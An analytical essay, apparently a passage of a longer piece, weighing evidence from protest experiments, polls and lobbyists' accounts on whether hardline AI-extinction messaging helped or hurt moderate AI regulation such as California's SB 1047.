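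The size of the effect is easy to overstate. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent of the public, which Social Change Lab translates into 1.75 million people. Its own estimates credit the blockades with much less. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, so the blockades would account for:

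0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

Average support actually rose by 0.06 points on the same scale. Even if the link is entirely causal, the blockades account for only about a third of that rise. Social Change Lab accepts that COP27 may have contributed to the rest.

Support for climate policies also rose, but people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil did not account for the rise. If anything, their support tended to fall slightly, though this could be chance (p = 0.19). There were also signs of polarisation, with greater awareness of Just Stop Oil linked to less support for climate policies among people who had never identified with Friends of the Earth and more support among those who already did.

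### Less favourable results

Dasch and colleagues ran two more experiments on tactics. In Britain, 485 people read an invented newspaper article about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Some read that both groups were peaceful, while others read that the smaller group had harassed people who ignored its petition and that a security guard had been injured at its demonstration. Reading about the violence raised people's willingness to join or fund the peaceful group from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale, a bigger gain than either of Simpson's.

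The same readers also rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme (2.32 rather than 2.08), although its description had not changed. This looks like slight guilt by association, and it counts against the idea that moderates benefit because they seem less radical.

Dasch and colleagues then had 455 Americans read an article about a campaign against fracking, and found no clear gain in support for the moderates overall. Support rose by about half a point among people who sympathised with environmentalism and stayed the same among those who did not. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, a radical flank mainly raises support for moderates among people who already sympathise with their cause.

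The largest of these experiments found that extreme protest did not raise support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a test on 8,001 French citizens, nearly three times as many people as in Simpson and colleagues' work. It compared a control group with people who read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

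Two of the three researchers who ran the favourable American experiments had already found something similar. In six experiments, *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that blocking highways, vandalising property and other extreme actions reduced support for the movement responsible. In five of the six, they also reduced support for its central cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments with the same result, but some of them probably overlap with the six, so they should not count as separate evidence.

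These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

| Study of radical tactics | Participants | Support for a separate moderate group | Support for the policies or wider cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, United States | 1,116 | Rose | No change detected |
| Climate, United States | 1,656 | Rose | No change detected |
| Just Stop Oil, Britain | 1,415 | Rose with awareness | No clear link |
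| University catering, Britain | 485 | Rose | Not reported |
| Fracking, United States | 455 | No clear change | Not reported |
| Climate, France | 8,001 | Did not rise | Fell |
| *The activist's dilemma*, six experiments | Not given | Not reported | Fell in five of six |

The last column matters most for AI regulation because moderate AI groups aim to get testing, disclosure and similar rules into law. None of the studies in the table found that radical tactics raised support for policies, even where a moderate group became more popular.

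Other researchers have found no loss of support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and the other of 511 Britons. Blockades and spray paint alienated people from the activists but not from climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) also found that people disliked mass obstruction but did not become significantly less supportive of climate goals. The realistic effect on policy support therefore ranges from none to a loss.

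### From climate protests to AI

These results suggest that the op-ed did little to help moderate AI policies. It made a radical demand by lawful means, and Simpson and colleagues found no reliable benefit from radical demands. Readers also had no obvious moderate group to compare it with. Yudkowsky mentioned the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, but most readers would not have known of any organisation that wanted testing and licences instead.

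The op-ed's talk of airstrikes complicates the prediction. The radical animal rights activists in Simpson's experiment sometimes advocated violence, so some readers may have reacted to Yudkowsky as they would to such a group. But those activists also blocked traffic and threw blood, and the experiment can't separate the effects of their words and their actions. Readers of the whole op-ed could see that Yudkowsky meant force by states, but people who knew only the misquotation about bombing data centres could easily have taken it for a call to sabotage.

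*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. If the airstrike line belongs in that category, it would probably reduce support for Yudkowsky and perhaps slightly increase support for more moderate organisations. The prediction for testing and licensing hardly changes, because radical tactics in these studies either did not change support for policies or reduced it.

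Threats or violence by AI activists would be a much clearer case of radical tactics, and the group responsible would very probably lose a good deal of support. In theory moderates could gain by contrast, as they did in the experiment where activists advocated violence against farmers. Expecting that for AI seems optimistic, because people would have to be able to tell the groups apart. The people in Simpson's experiments read a separate description of each group, and about nine in ten Britons said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab suggests the effect may work best in large movements where the line between radicals and moderates is clear.

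In AI, the line between moderates and hardliners is blurred. The Future of Life Institute has called for both a pause and ordinary audits. PauseAI, which wants an international halt, has also campaigned over Google DeepMind's alleged breach of voluntary testing commitments. If someone who feared extinction attacked a laboratory, few people would know which organisations had wanted only incident reports. Moderates could try to distance themselves from hardliners in advance, which Simpson and colleagues think would strengthen the contrast. Yudkowsky's argument against private violence likewise serves to distance hardliners from people who use it.

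Peaceful protest seems less likely to lose public support than confrontational protest. In the German experiments in *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, people who learned of ordinary demonstrations became more sympathetic to the climate movement than a control group. Blockades and attacks on art made people less sympathetic, particularly on the left. Support on the right was already low and did not change. A blockade of an AI company's offices might therefore mostly alienate people who had been inclined to agree with the protesters.

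Supporters of a hard line often cite Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group that demanded net-zero emissions by 2025. A commenter on *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* argues that this demand helped bring the milder target of 2050 into the mainstream. It may have, but Extinction Rebellion was also known for disruptive protests, so we can't tell from its history what a radical demand does alone. A campaign for an AI ban that relied on books and op-eds would copy the radical demand without the protests.

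### The missing experiment on AI

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to read a maximalist AI demand and then measured their support for moderate rules. The climate and animal rights results are therefore the best available guide, although AI differs from both subjects. Far fewer people have a settled view about licensing large AI models than about eating meat, so a hardline message could shape people's first impression of the whole subject.

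Two studies described earlier come fairly close to testing this. But the articles in Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* did not demand a ban, and the Existential Risk Observatory tested the op-ed without a control group and did not ask about ordinary rules.

The Observatory's results still allow a rough test of whether an extreme demand makes a milder one look reasonable. If Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite halt had that effect, his readers should have been especially keen on a six-month pause, but people who had watched Russell or Marcus were keener. The groups were small, but the result doesn't suggest that the best way to win support for a modest measure is to demand a stricter one.

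The Harvard event points the other way. The audience was asked, before and after hearing Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, about the milder claim that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Persuasion explains this at least as well as contrast does, since anyone Soares convinced would agree more strongly with both claims. People who agree that reducing the risk should be a priority also may not support a particular law.

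### Standards, a ban and no rules in one poll

Campaigners who want to show that a ban makes standards attractive can cite the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June 2026 poll that gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies. The standards were mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than existing systems, until research proved that more powerful ones would be safe.

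| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Standards, or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| No local data centre, or one without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No local data centre, or one with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for the ban was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation, but 21 per cent when the alternative was standards, which 66 per cent preferred. This drop can happen without anyone changing their mind, because a voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban. The same voters apparently answered both questions. If so, at least 29 per cent (63 + 66 − 100) made both of those choices.

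A contrast effect would mean that hearing about the ban made standards more popular than they would otherwise have been. To test for one, a pollster would have to ask half the voters about standards straight away and the other half after they had read a case for a ban. We can't tell from the 78 per cent who chose standards over no regulation whether there was such an effect, because there is no second group to compare them with.

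The data-centre questions have the same limitation. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) says that attaching safeguards reduces opposition from 57 to 38 per cent, but voters were choosing between a different pair of options each time. The safeguards also covered more than AI safety, since they could include retraining for workers who lost their jobs.

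A separate survey suggests that the 57 per cent was not just a reaction to the words "no AI-specific regulation". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 61 per cent of 1,320 adult citizens opposed a data centre near their home that summer. Opposition had risen by 12 points in four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent. A hard line on one part of the AI industry had become much more popular, with no visible effect on the general demand for regulation.

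Wording matters within the AI Policy Institute's poll too. Eighty-two per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That policy is quite close to the temporary ban, yet only 21 per cent chose the ban when safety standards were the alternative. The phrase "smarter than humans" may explain some of the difference, and people's tendency to agree with reasonable-sounding statements may explain some too. But many voters probably see safety standards as a way to get the same protection.

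The AI Policy Institute is not neutral. It calls its research independent, but it designed the questions and promotes the results as evidence for federal oversight, including in *New Polling*, which covers close House and Senate races. According to its report on the June survey, most policy questions set each option against its strongest objection. The three questions about standards, a ban and no regulation did not. Voters read that standards would help prevent bioweapons and loss of human control, but they read nothing about cost or slower innovation.

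This probably inflated support for standards, though not enough to create the majority. When another question in the poll included the risk of red tape and slower innovation, 68 per cent still preferred a formal safety review to light-touch oversight, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. The voters came from an opt-in online panel. In 2023 YouGov repeated some of the institute's earlier questions and got similar answers, which is reassuring about the panel, but repeating the questions doesn't show whether their wording affected the answers.

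The poll suggests how a demand for a ban could help moderates without changing anyone's opinion of standards. An AI company that expects no regulation has good reason to oppose mandatory testing. If it thinks the realistic alternative is a ban, which voters prefer to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, it is better off accepting testing. A town council that can refuse a data centre already has this kind of leverage. Hardliners could give moderates in Washington the same leverage only if legislators and companies believed that a ban could pass.

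## What policymakers, their staff and the people who lobby them report

Hardliners can give moderates leverage only if officials take the hardliners seriously, and polls of the public include almost no officials. Most of what we know about officials' reactions comes from campaigners describing their own meetings with officials. These accounts are much weaker evidence than a good experiment, but they concern the people who write the rules.

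### The laughter at the White House

The best record from the week of the op-ed is the White House transcript of the press briefing on 30 March 2023, the day after the op-ed appeared. A reporter first asked about the pause letter. He told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. She answered seriously, saying that the administration had already addressed several of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October. She added that a "comprehensive process" for dealing with AI's risks was under way.

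The reporter then turned to the op-ed. He said an expert believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. She and the room laughed, and she told him that his delivery was "quite something". He said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She repeated that a comprehensive process was in place and added that the White House had seen "the letter" and understood its concerns. A minute later she thanked him for the drama, and another reporter apologetically moved on to "a little more serious topic", Russia's arrest of an American journalist.

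The laughter is some evidence that the claim sounded absurd to people in Washington. But the reporter phrased his question as a joke, and the audience was the press corps, not the officials who worked on AI. Jean-Pierre's answers on policy hardly changed after the op-ed came up. She used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times in the exchange, twice before anyone mentioned it.

She also seems to have confused the two texts, since she answered a question about the op-ed by referring to the letter. Moderates had feared this. The letter's signatories had not mentioned extinction, yet within a minute or two their request for regulation had become part of a joke about the end of the world. But the op-ed did reach the president's spokeswoman within a day, which very few magazine articles do.

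### Wasil's meetings in Congress

Akash Wasil would probably have noticed if the op-ed had made the whole subject seem ridiculous. He worked on policy for the Center for AI Safety and had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He described them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath in which he uses the username Orpheus.

Wasil had asked between ten and twenty people in AI governance for advice before he went. Most thought the meetings were important but were unsure how to approach them, and one prominent person told him not to go. Most staffers had no firm opinion and were eager for someone to explain the basics, such as what a large language model is, though he had half expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some said they could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and a few were already worried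 about something like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

Concern rarely led to action. Many staffers were glad somebody was working on the problem but had no plans to do so themselves. About one office in ten was considering legislation. Wasil counted about four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to advance a bill, equal to 6 to 8 per cent of the number of meetings. He thought finding them probably accounted for most of the trip's value.

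His request was moderate. He was drafting a response to a government consultation on AI accountability that proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, and staffers often asked whether he had turned it into a draft bill. He was open about the possibility that people might lose control of AI, but he presented it as one of several dangers and seldom as his main point. His meetings are therefore evidence of how staffers responded to talk of extinction combined with a request for licensing. They might have responded differently to a lobbyist who predicted near-certain death and asked for a worldwide halt.

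The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May, partway through his visit, and he began to cite it. He doesn't compare the meetings before and after that date, though a comparison would have been informative. He says the statement mattered far more than he had expected, but he had helped to draft it, so he is not a neutral judge.

In hindsight, Wasil would have stressed loss of control more. He found Washington's AI safety community too hostile to plain speaking, but thought some of its members would lose influence if they were completely direct. This suggests that the best approach may depend on who is speaking.

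The meetings are fairly good evidence that the op-ed had not made congressional offices unwilling to discuss the subject two months later. They can't show that it made offices more willing, because staffers had also seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. Staffers were so interested in AI that Wasil doubted he could have had as many meetings about anything else.

### How much a warm reception proves

Wasil warned that he had trouble telling how well his meetings had gone, because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not have told him if he had wasted their time or made AI safety look worse.

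Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we begin with even odds that a message works, meaning that it makes officials more willing to support modest regulation. If it works, a lobbyist reports a warm reception 80 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, officials are still polite, and the lobbyist reports a warm reception 60 per cent of the time. After one such report, the probability that the message works is:

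(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

The report raises the probability only from 50 to 57 per cent. A lobbyist's report of a cold reception is more informative, because polite officials rarely respond coldly. A public endorsement can be even more informative, because an official who only wants to be pleasant has little reason to risk embarrassment. The third row below assumes that 30 per cent of officials endorse a message that works and 5 per cent endorse one that doesn't.

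| What the lobbyist reports | How often, if the message works | How often, if it doesn't | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reception | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Cold reception | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Public endorsement | 30% | 5% | 86% |

Ten warm receptions for the same lobbyist are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Independent receptions would each multiply the odds by 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, so ten would raise even odds to about 18 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. Meetings with the same lobbyist are not independent, because a charming lobbyist will get warm receptions with almost any message, and one who remembers meetings too fondly will misremember them all in the same direction.

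Wasil had some better evidence than staffers' friendliness. A few sent him drafts that their offices were working on or introduced him to colleagues, and he met two members of Congress this way. These favours required more from staffers than politeness, although they may have been responding to his knowledge of AI rather than to his warnings.

### Soares's case for speaking bluntly

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks most people who lobby on AI are far too timid. He argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners pick up on shame, so presenting extinction as an embarrassing opinion invites them to treat it as one. He thinks speakers are more likely to get a serious answer if they present extinction as an obvious and serious danger.

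His best-known example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger fear, that AI systems would improve themselves into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and wipe out humanity. The official feared this could begin within three years.

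A critic who replied to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* accepted the story but argued that it shows which beliefs about AI go over well with officials, not how people should voice them. This seems right. The official already held the alarming belief, and none of the guests had put it to them bluntly, so the dinner isn't evidence that bluntness persuades anyone. It does show that cautious lobbyists can underestimate how worried their listeners are.

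The same critic thought speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so, because the listener may start to wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe. He uses "courage" to mean naming the danger one actually fears, and he thinks people can do this politely while working with officials on whatever they agree about. His advice, read this way, is compatible with asking for modest rules. It is also quite different from the approach in the op-ed, where Yudkowsky rejected a six-month pause as too little.

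Soares gives a fuller list of reasons for bluntness in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website of his book with Yudkowsky. He writes that people notice when campaigners hide their real concern, and that rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop superintelligence. He also thinks there may be too little time to lead officials gradually from familiar problems to the worst one. These reasons apply mostly to campaigners who want to prevent superintelligence. Someone who wants incident reporting for its own sake isn't hiding a larger concern and doesn't need to mention extinction.

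His other main evidence is the response to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. This is an impressive rate for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But he also reports that most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so in public at the time he wrote. By the reasoning above, the private praise is weak evidence, and the refusals suggest that politicians still saw a risk in being associated with the message.

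Soares also writes in the essay that he urged friends who were drafting SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, to make it explicitly about extinction. He recalls telling them that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would improve the wider debate, though he concedes that his memory could be hindsight. If he is right, bluntness might lose moderates a law now but improve the chance of stronger laws later. A friend who had worked on the bill took its failure as evidence that it should have been milder, while Soares took it as evidence for his own advice. He acknowledges that the failure doesn't help to decide between their views, because both can explain it.

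They also disagree about timing. The friend was surprised by how many respectable people endorsed the book, but pointed out that success with blunt statements in 2025 doesn't mean they would have worked in 2023. The critic attributed the change in Washington almost entirely to more capable AI. Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. But GPT-4 had been released by then, so more capable AI could still explain the change.

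Harsher language had plainly alienated one person who replied, Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Another commenter had said AI researchers should be treated as evil, and others had brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Barak wrote that such comparisons did not make him want to deal with the people who made them, and that radicals often hurt their own causes. Yet he had preordered Soares's book despite thinking its title untrue; he could tolerate the prediction that everyone would die much more easily than the accusation that AI researchers were evil.

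### A hundred signatures under the word "extinction"

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, asks British parliamentarians to sign a statement, which is better evidence of support than a warm reception. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its lobbyist Leticia García Martínez (2025) makes the same point about politeness as Wasil and says she looks for "tangible signals" instead. One in three of the lawmakers she had met by mid-May 2025 had publicly backed the campaign.

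When ControlAI showed staffers and MPs its draft, they all predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", according to García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. At times she believed them. By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. Experienced people in Parliament had misjudged what their colleagues would sign, which is a reason to be cautious when other insiders say that a message is politically impossible.

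The statement's wording helps to explain its success, because parliamentarians can sign it without predicting extinction or supporting a ban. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. It also says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, but that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It calls for Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

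García Martínez uses the same technique in person. If she says that AI could cause extinction, the listener asks how, and she has to prove it without any scientific standing of her own. So she hands over the Center for AI Safety's statement and lets the parliamentarian read the list of names. When some suspect that the company heads who signed are exaggerating to attract investment, she points to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the dangers. Her briefings are evidence that the May 2023 statement was still useful to lobbyists years later. A lobbyist could hardly use the op-ed this way, because its authority rests on one man's argument.

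ControlAI raised its harder demand later. García Martínez writes that as parliamentarians learned more, the conversations moved towards prohibiting superintelligence. In December 2025 some MPs publicly called for a prohibition. A modest request seems to have prepared some politicians for an extreme one, which is the reverse of the contrast effect. An opponent of regulation might see that as a reason to refuse the modest request.

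*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed assessment of the campaign. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among politicians who were not already supporters when they had a meeting, nearly half went on to sign.

The campaign was among the fastest in recent British politics, according to a comparison with eight others, though that depends partly on who is counted.

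| Campaign | Signatories | Time | Signatories per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislators | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | about 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership (MPs only) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (MPs and peers) | 246 | about 66 months | 3.7 |

ControlAI recruited fewer than half as many MPs per month as the People's Pledge. That is still a strong result, since it had only about three lobbyists, who began with no contacts in Parliament and worked on a subject few politicians knew. The People's Pledge, by contrast, had 61 per cent public support before it started, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

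None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the word "extinction". To do that, ControlAI would have had to show half of the parliamentarians a version without the word, which might have won fewer signatures or more. García Martínez herself names other influences, including public anger about sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Early signatures also helped bring in later ones, because once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had joined, joining felt safer and supporters began to introduce their colleagues.

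ControlAI can have briefed only about one in nine British parliamentarians. It held a little over 160 meetings, and lgonza puts the signatories at about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of roughly 1,400. Those who accepted an invitation from a group that warns about AI were probably more curious or more worried than the rest, so we can't assume that nearly half of the others would sign too.

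The assessment's authors also have a stake in its findings, as they acknowledge. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and they recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. Their stake is less of a worry here than it would be for an account of a private conversation, because signatures are public and others can check them.

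The signatures haven't yet led to a law. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, has also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted. Such bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government controls most parliamentary time, and ControlAI has had much less access to ministers than to backbenchers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

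### Agreement without public pressure

An official who accepts the warning may still not act on it. PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the campaigners but told them she could not act without more public support, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

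Bricmont's answer fits what Wasil saw in Congress, where staffers were concerned but had many other priorities. It also fits the polls, in which many voters fear AI but few rank it among their main concerns. If AI's low priority is the real obstacle, it would make little difference whether a lobbyist talks about extinction or safety standards in a private meeting. The effect of hardline messages would depend mainly on whether they make more voters write to their representatives.

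The story warrants caution because it suits the people who tell it. Da Rui and Fournes were asking for donations to build a mass movement, and an official who says that only public support is missing strengthens their appeal. The remark may also have been a polite way to decline, since a politician commits to nothing by telling campaigners that she agrees with them but cannot act.

Another member at the conference, Ondřej Kolář, said on the record that AI was a great tool and that "something terrible might happen" without regulation of the pace of development, PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports. The organisers demanded a pause, but the words they quoted from him were about regulation. The event may have moved him towards regulation, or he may have gone because he already favoured it.

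Campaigners disagree about how to create the public pressure. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that such warnings worked on British parliamentarians but argues that they are a poor way to get ordinary people to organise and write letters. In a reply to Soares's essay, a former member of PauseAI's international organisation described reaching the opposite view after about a year there. The group had tried to recruit people through their other grievances and had shared its material with a Facebook group of 80,000 artists who opposed generative AI. Nobody responded, and a few media campaigns about copyright got little attention. This is one group's experience, but it is more believable than most reports of success because campaigners have little to gain from reporting their failures.

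Campaigners' reports can also omit how many policymakers attended an event. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that a film screening in Parliament helped inform MPs and peers about AI legislation. A reader asked whether one or two MPs had come or dozens, and remembered hearing that it was closer to one or two.

Almost everyone who describes meetings with policymakers has something at stake. The head of a think tank argues in *The current bottleneck is political will* that policymakers still worry about the wrong risks, and calls their own stake either "a conflict of interest or two years of data". Both descriptions fit, because people who lobby for a living know the most about how officials react and have the most reason to say that lobbying works. Those who report harm from hardline messaging have interests too. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who have complained of a backlash, work for Anthropic,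 which any strict rules would bind.

### What officials have said themselves

Officials' own statements avoid some of these problems. By lgonza's count, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign. Other legislators may have been afraid of the subject in 2023 or, just as plausibly, few of them had been given the chance to sign.

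By 2025 a cabinet minister was willing to raise loss of control in public. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told a security conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, in a passage that García Martínez quotes. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, as a supporter, but we can't tell from the list what persuaded him, or when.

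Such citations may not show which warning had influence. A minister who first took the danger seriously after reading an article about airstrikes would still have good reason to cite Bengio in a speech, so respectable sources will tend to get credit for some of the influence of alarming ones. Harm will also tend to go unreported, because an official who lost interest after laughing at the op-ed would be unlikely to say so.

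Interviews could reveal some of this, but memory would be a serious problem. Officials have seen far more capable AI systems since 2023, so they may remember being more worried then than they were. They may also remember an article as important because people still argue about it. The White House transcript doesn't have these problems because it was made the same day.

The statements most relevant to moderates come from two former officials who read Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, said he was sceptical that AI was heading towards human extinction but thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. R.P. Eddy, who once worked on the National Security Council, told readers to demand guardrails and said he would keep betting on humanity. Both stopped short of the book's maximalist conclusion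 and still called for precautions. If hardline messages help moderates, they do so by prompting this kind of response. However, both men may well have favoured guardrails before they read the book, and publishers leave out comments from readers who found a book ridiculous.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, gave a more ambiguous answer in 2025, after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario that can end with AI killing almost everyone. An interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought Vance sounded determined to win a race, while Soares was encouraged that he had taken the question seriously. Both interpretations could be right, since an official can accept that the danger is worth discussing and still conclude that his country can't risk slowing down.

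## Whether hardline rhetoric strengthened the opponents of regulation

Officials seldom admit that a message put them off, so any damage to modest regulation should show most clearly in the public record of bills, votes and vetoes. Some supporters of AI regulation think hardliners did serious damage by giving its opponents an easy target.

Their argument has three steps. First, hardliners make extreme demands, which the press and social media spread. Second, opponents of regulation attach those demands to modest bills, so that a senator who proposes safety reports has to answer for calls for airstrikes on data centres. Third, undecided lawmakers withdraw because they don't want to look foolish or hostile to technology.

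The first step clearly happened, since a reporter raised the op-ed at the White House within a day. The other two steps are harder to show because many lawmakers had other reasons to oppose such bills.

### Two warnings from Anthropic

The best-known version of this argument is in Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts. He says they sounded like preachers or science fiction writers and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Amodei thinks this was bound to cause a backlash and leave the issue "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". By 2025, he says, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions.

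He doesn't name the voices, any bill they defeated or any legislator they alienated, so his account is hard to check. Near the end of the essay, he also attributes the gridlock to money. AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks this makes even the simplest restraints hard to pass. One of his examples is export controls on chips, which few people would associate with warnings of doom. If money can block export controls, it could have blocked safety standards too, whatever the hardliners said.

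The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei used "doomerism" as a slur and blamed the backlash on people being too pessimistic.

Jack Clark, who also works at Anthropic, had given a similar warning in June 2024 while looking back at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, when he worked there. OpenAI at first held back the full model for fear of misuse. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) points out that anyone could by then train an equally good model for about $20. Clark had come to distrust policies that depend on a confident forecast of danger. He worried that people who believe they are fighting for humanity's survival see no reason to compromise, don't notice how unreasonable they sound to everyone else, and create an organized opposition as they rally supporters.

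Clark's warning deserves more weight than Amodei's in one respect, because Clark forecast the change in political mood, while Amodei explained it afterwards. But the ideas that worried Clark included licences for developers and new government agencies, as well as a worldwide shutdown of AI development. Licensing is one of the moderates' own goals, so if it provokes a counter-reaction by itself, moderates would have faced one even if Yudkowsky had written nothing.

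Clark also said that many of these ideas were unpopular. That may have been true among the people he dealt with, but not among the general public, most of whom supported a federal agency in 2023. He later called AI policy work motivated by fear of the end of the world "very difficult" in *Import AI 410*, an issue of his newsletter.

Amodei and Clark's employer, Anthropic, has a stake in the matter because strict rules would bind it. It also campaigns for milder rules, such as disclosure, and has reason to want the public to see those rules as separate from the hardliners' demands. The two men may be right, but their word alone is not enough evidence.

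Opponents do attach extreme views to modest bills, as the second step of the argument claims. For example, Kevin Frazier (2026), who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, responded to Amodei's essay in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*. He welcomed the essay's attack on doomerism and called for an end to "doomer-driven reactionary laws". He had just criticised bills in Utah and Washington state that would make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they were using AI, a requirement unrelated to extinction.

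So the label did spread to modest bills, but in this case Frazier took it from a moderate who was criticising hardliners. Frazier also had objections that didn't depend on the label, such as that there is little evidence reminders work and that many state laws have no expiry date.

### What sank SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best test of the argument, because it was a fairly modest bill that came up while extinction warnings were prominent, and the governor had to explain his veto in writing. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans, take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down and pay for yearly outside audits.

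The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In August, Wiener weakened it on the industry's advice, removing a proposed state regulator and the penalty of perjury. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9.

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while the bill became milder. Some lawmakers may have been withdrawing their support, as the backlash argument predicts, but too few to block the bill. SB 1047 passed the Senate with nine votes more than the 21 it needed, and the Assembly with seven more than the required 41. It failed because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

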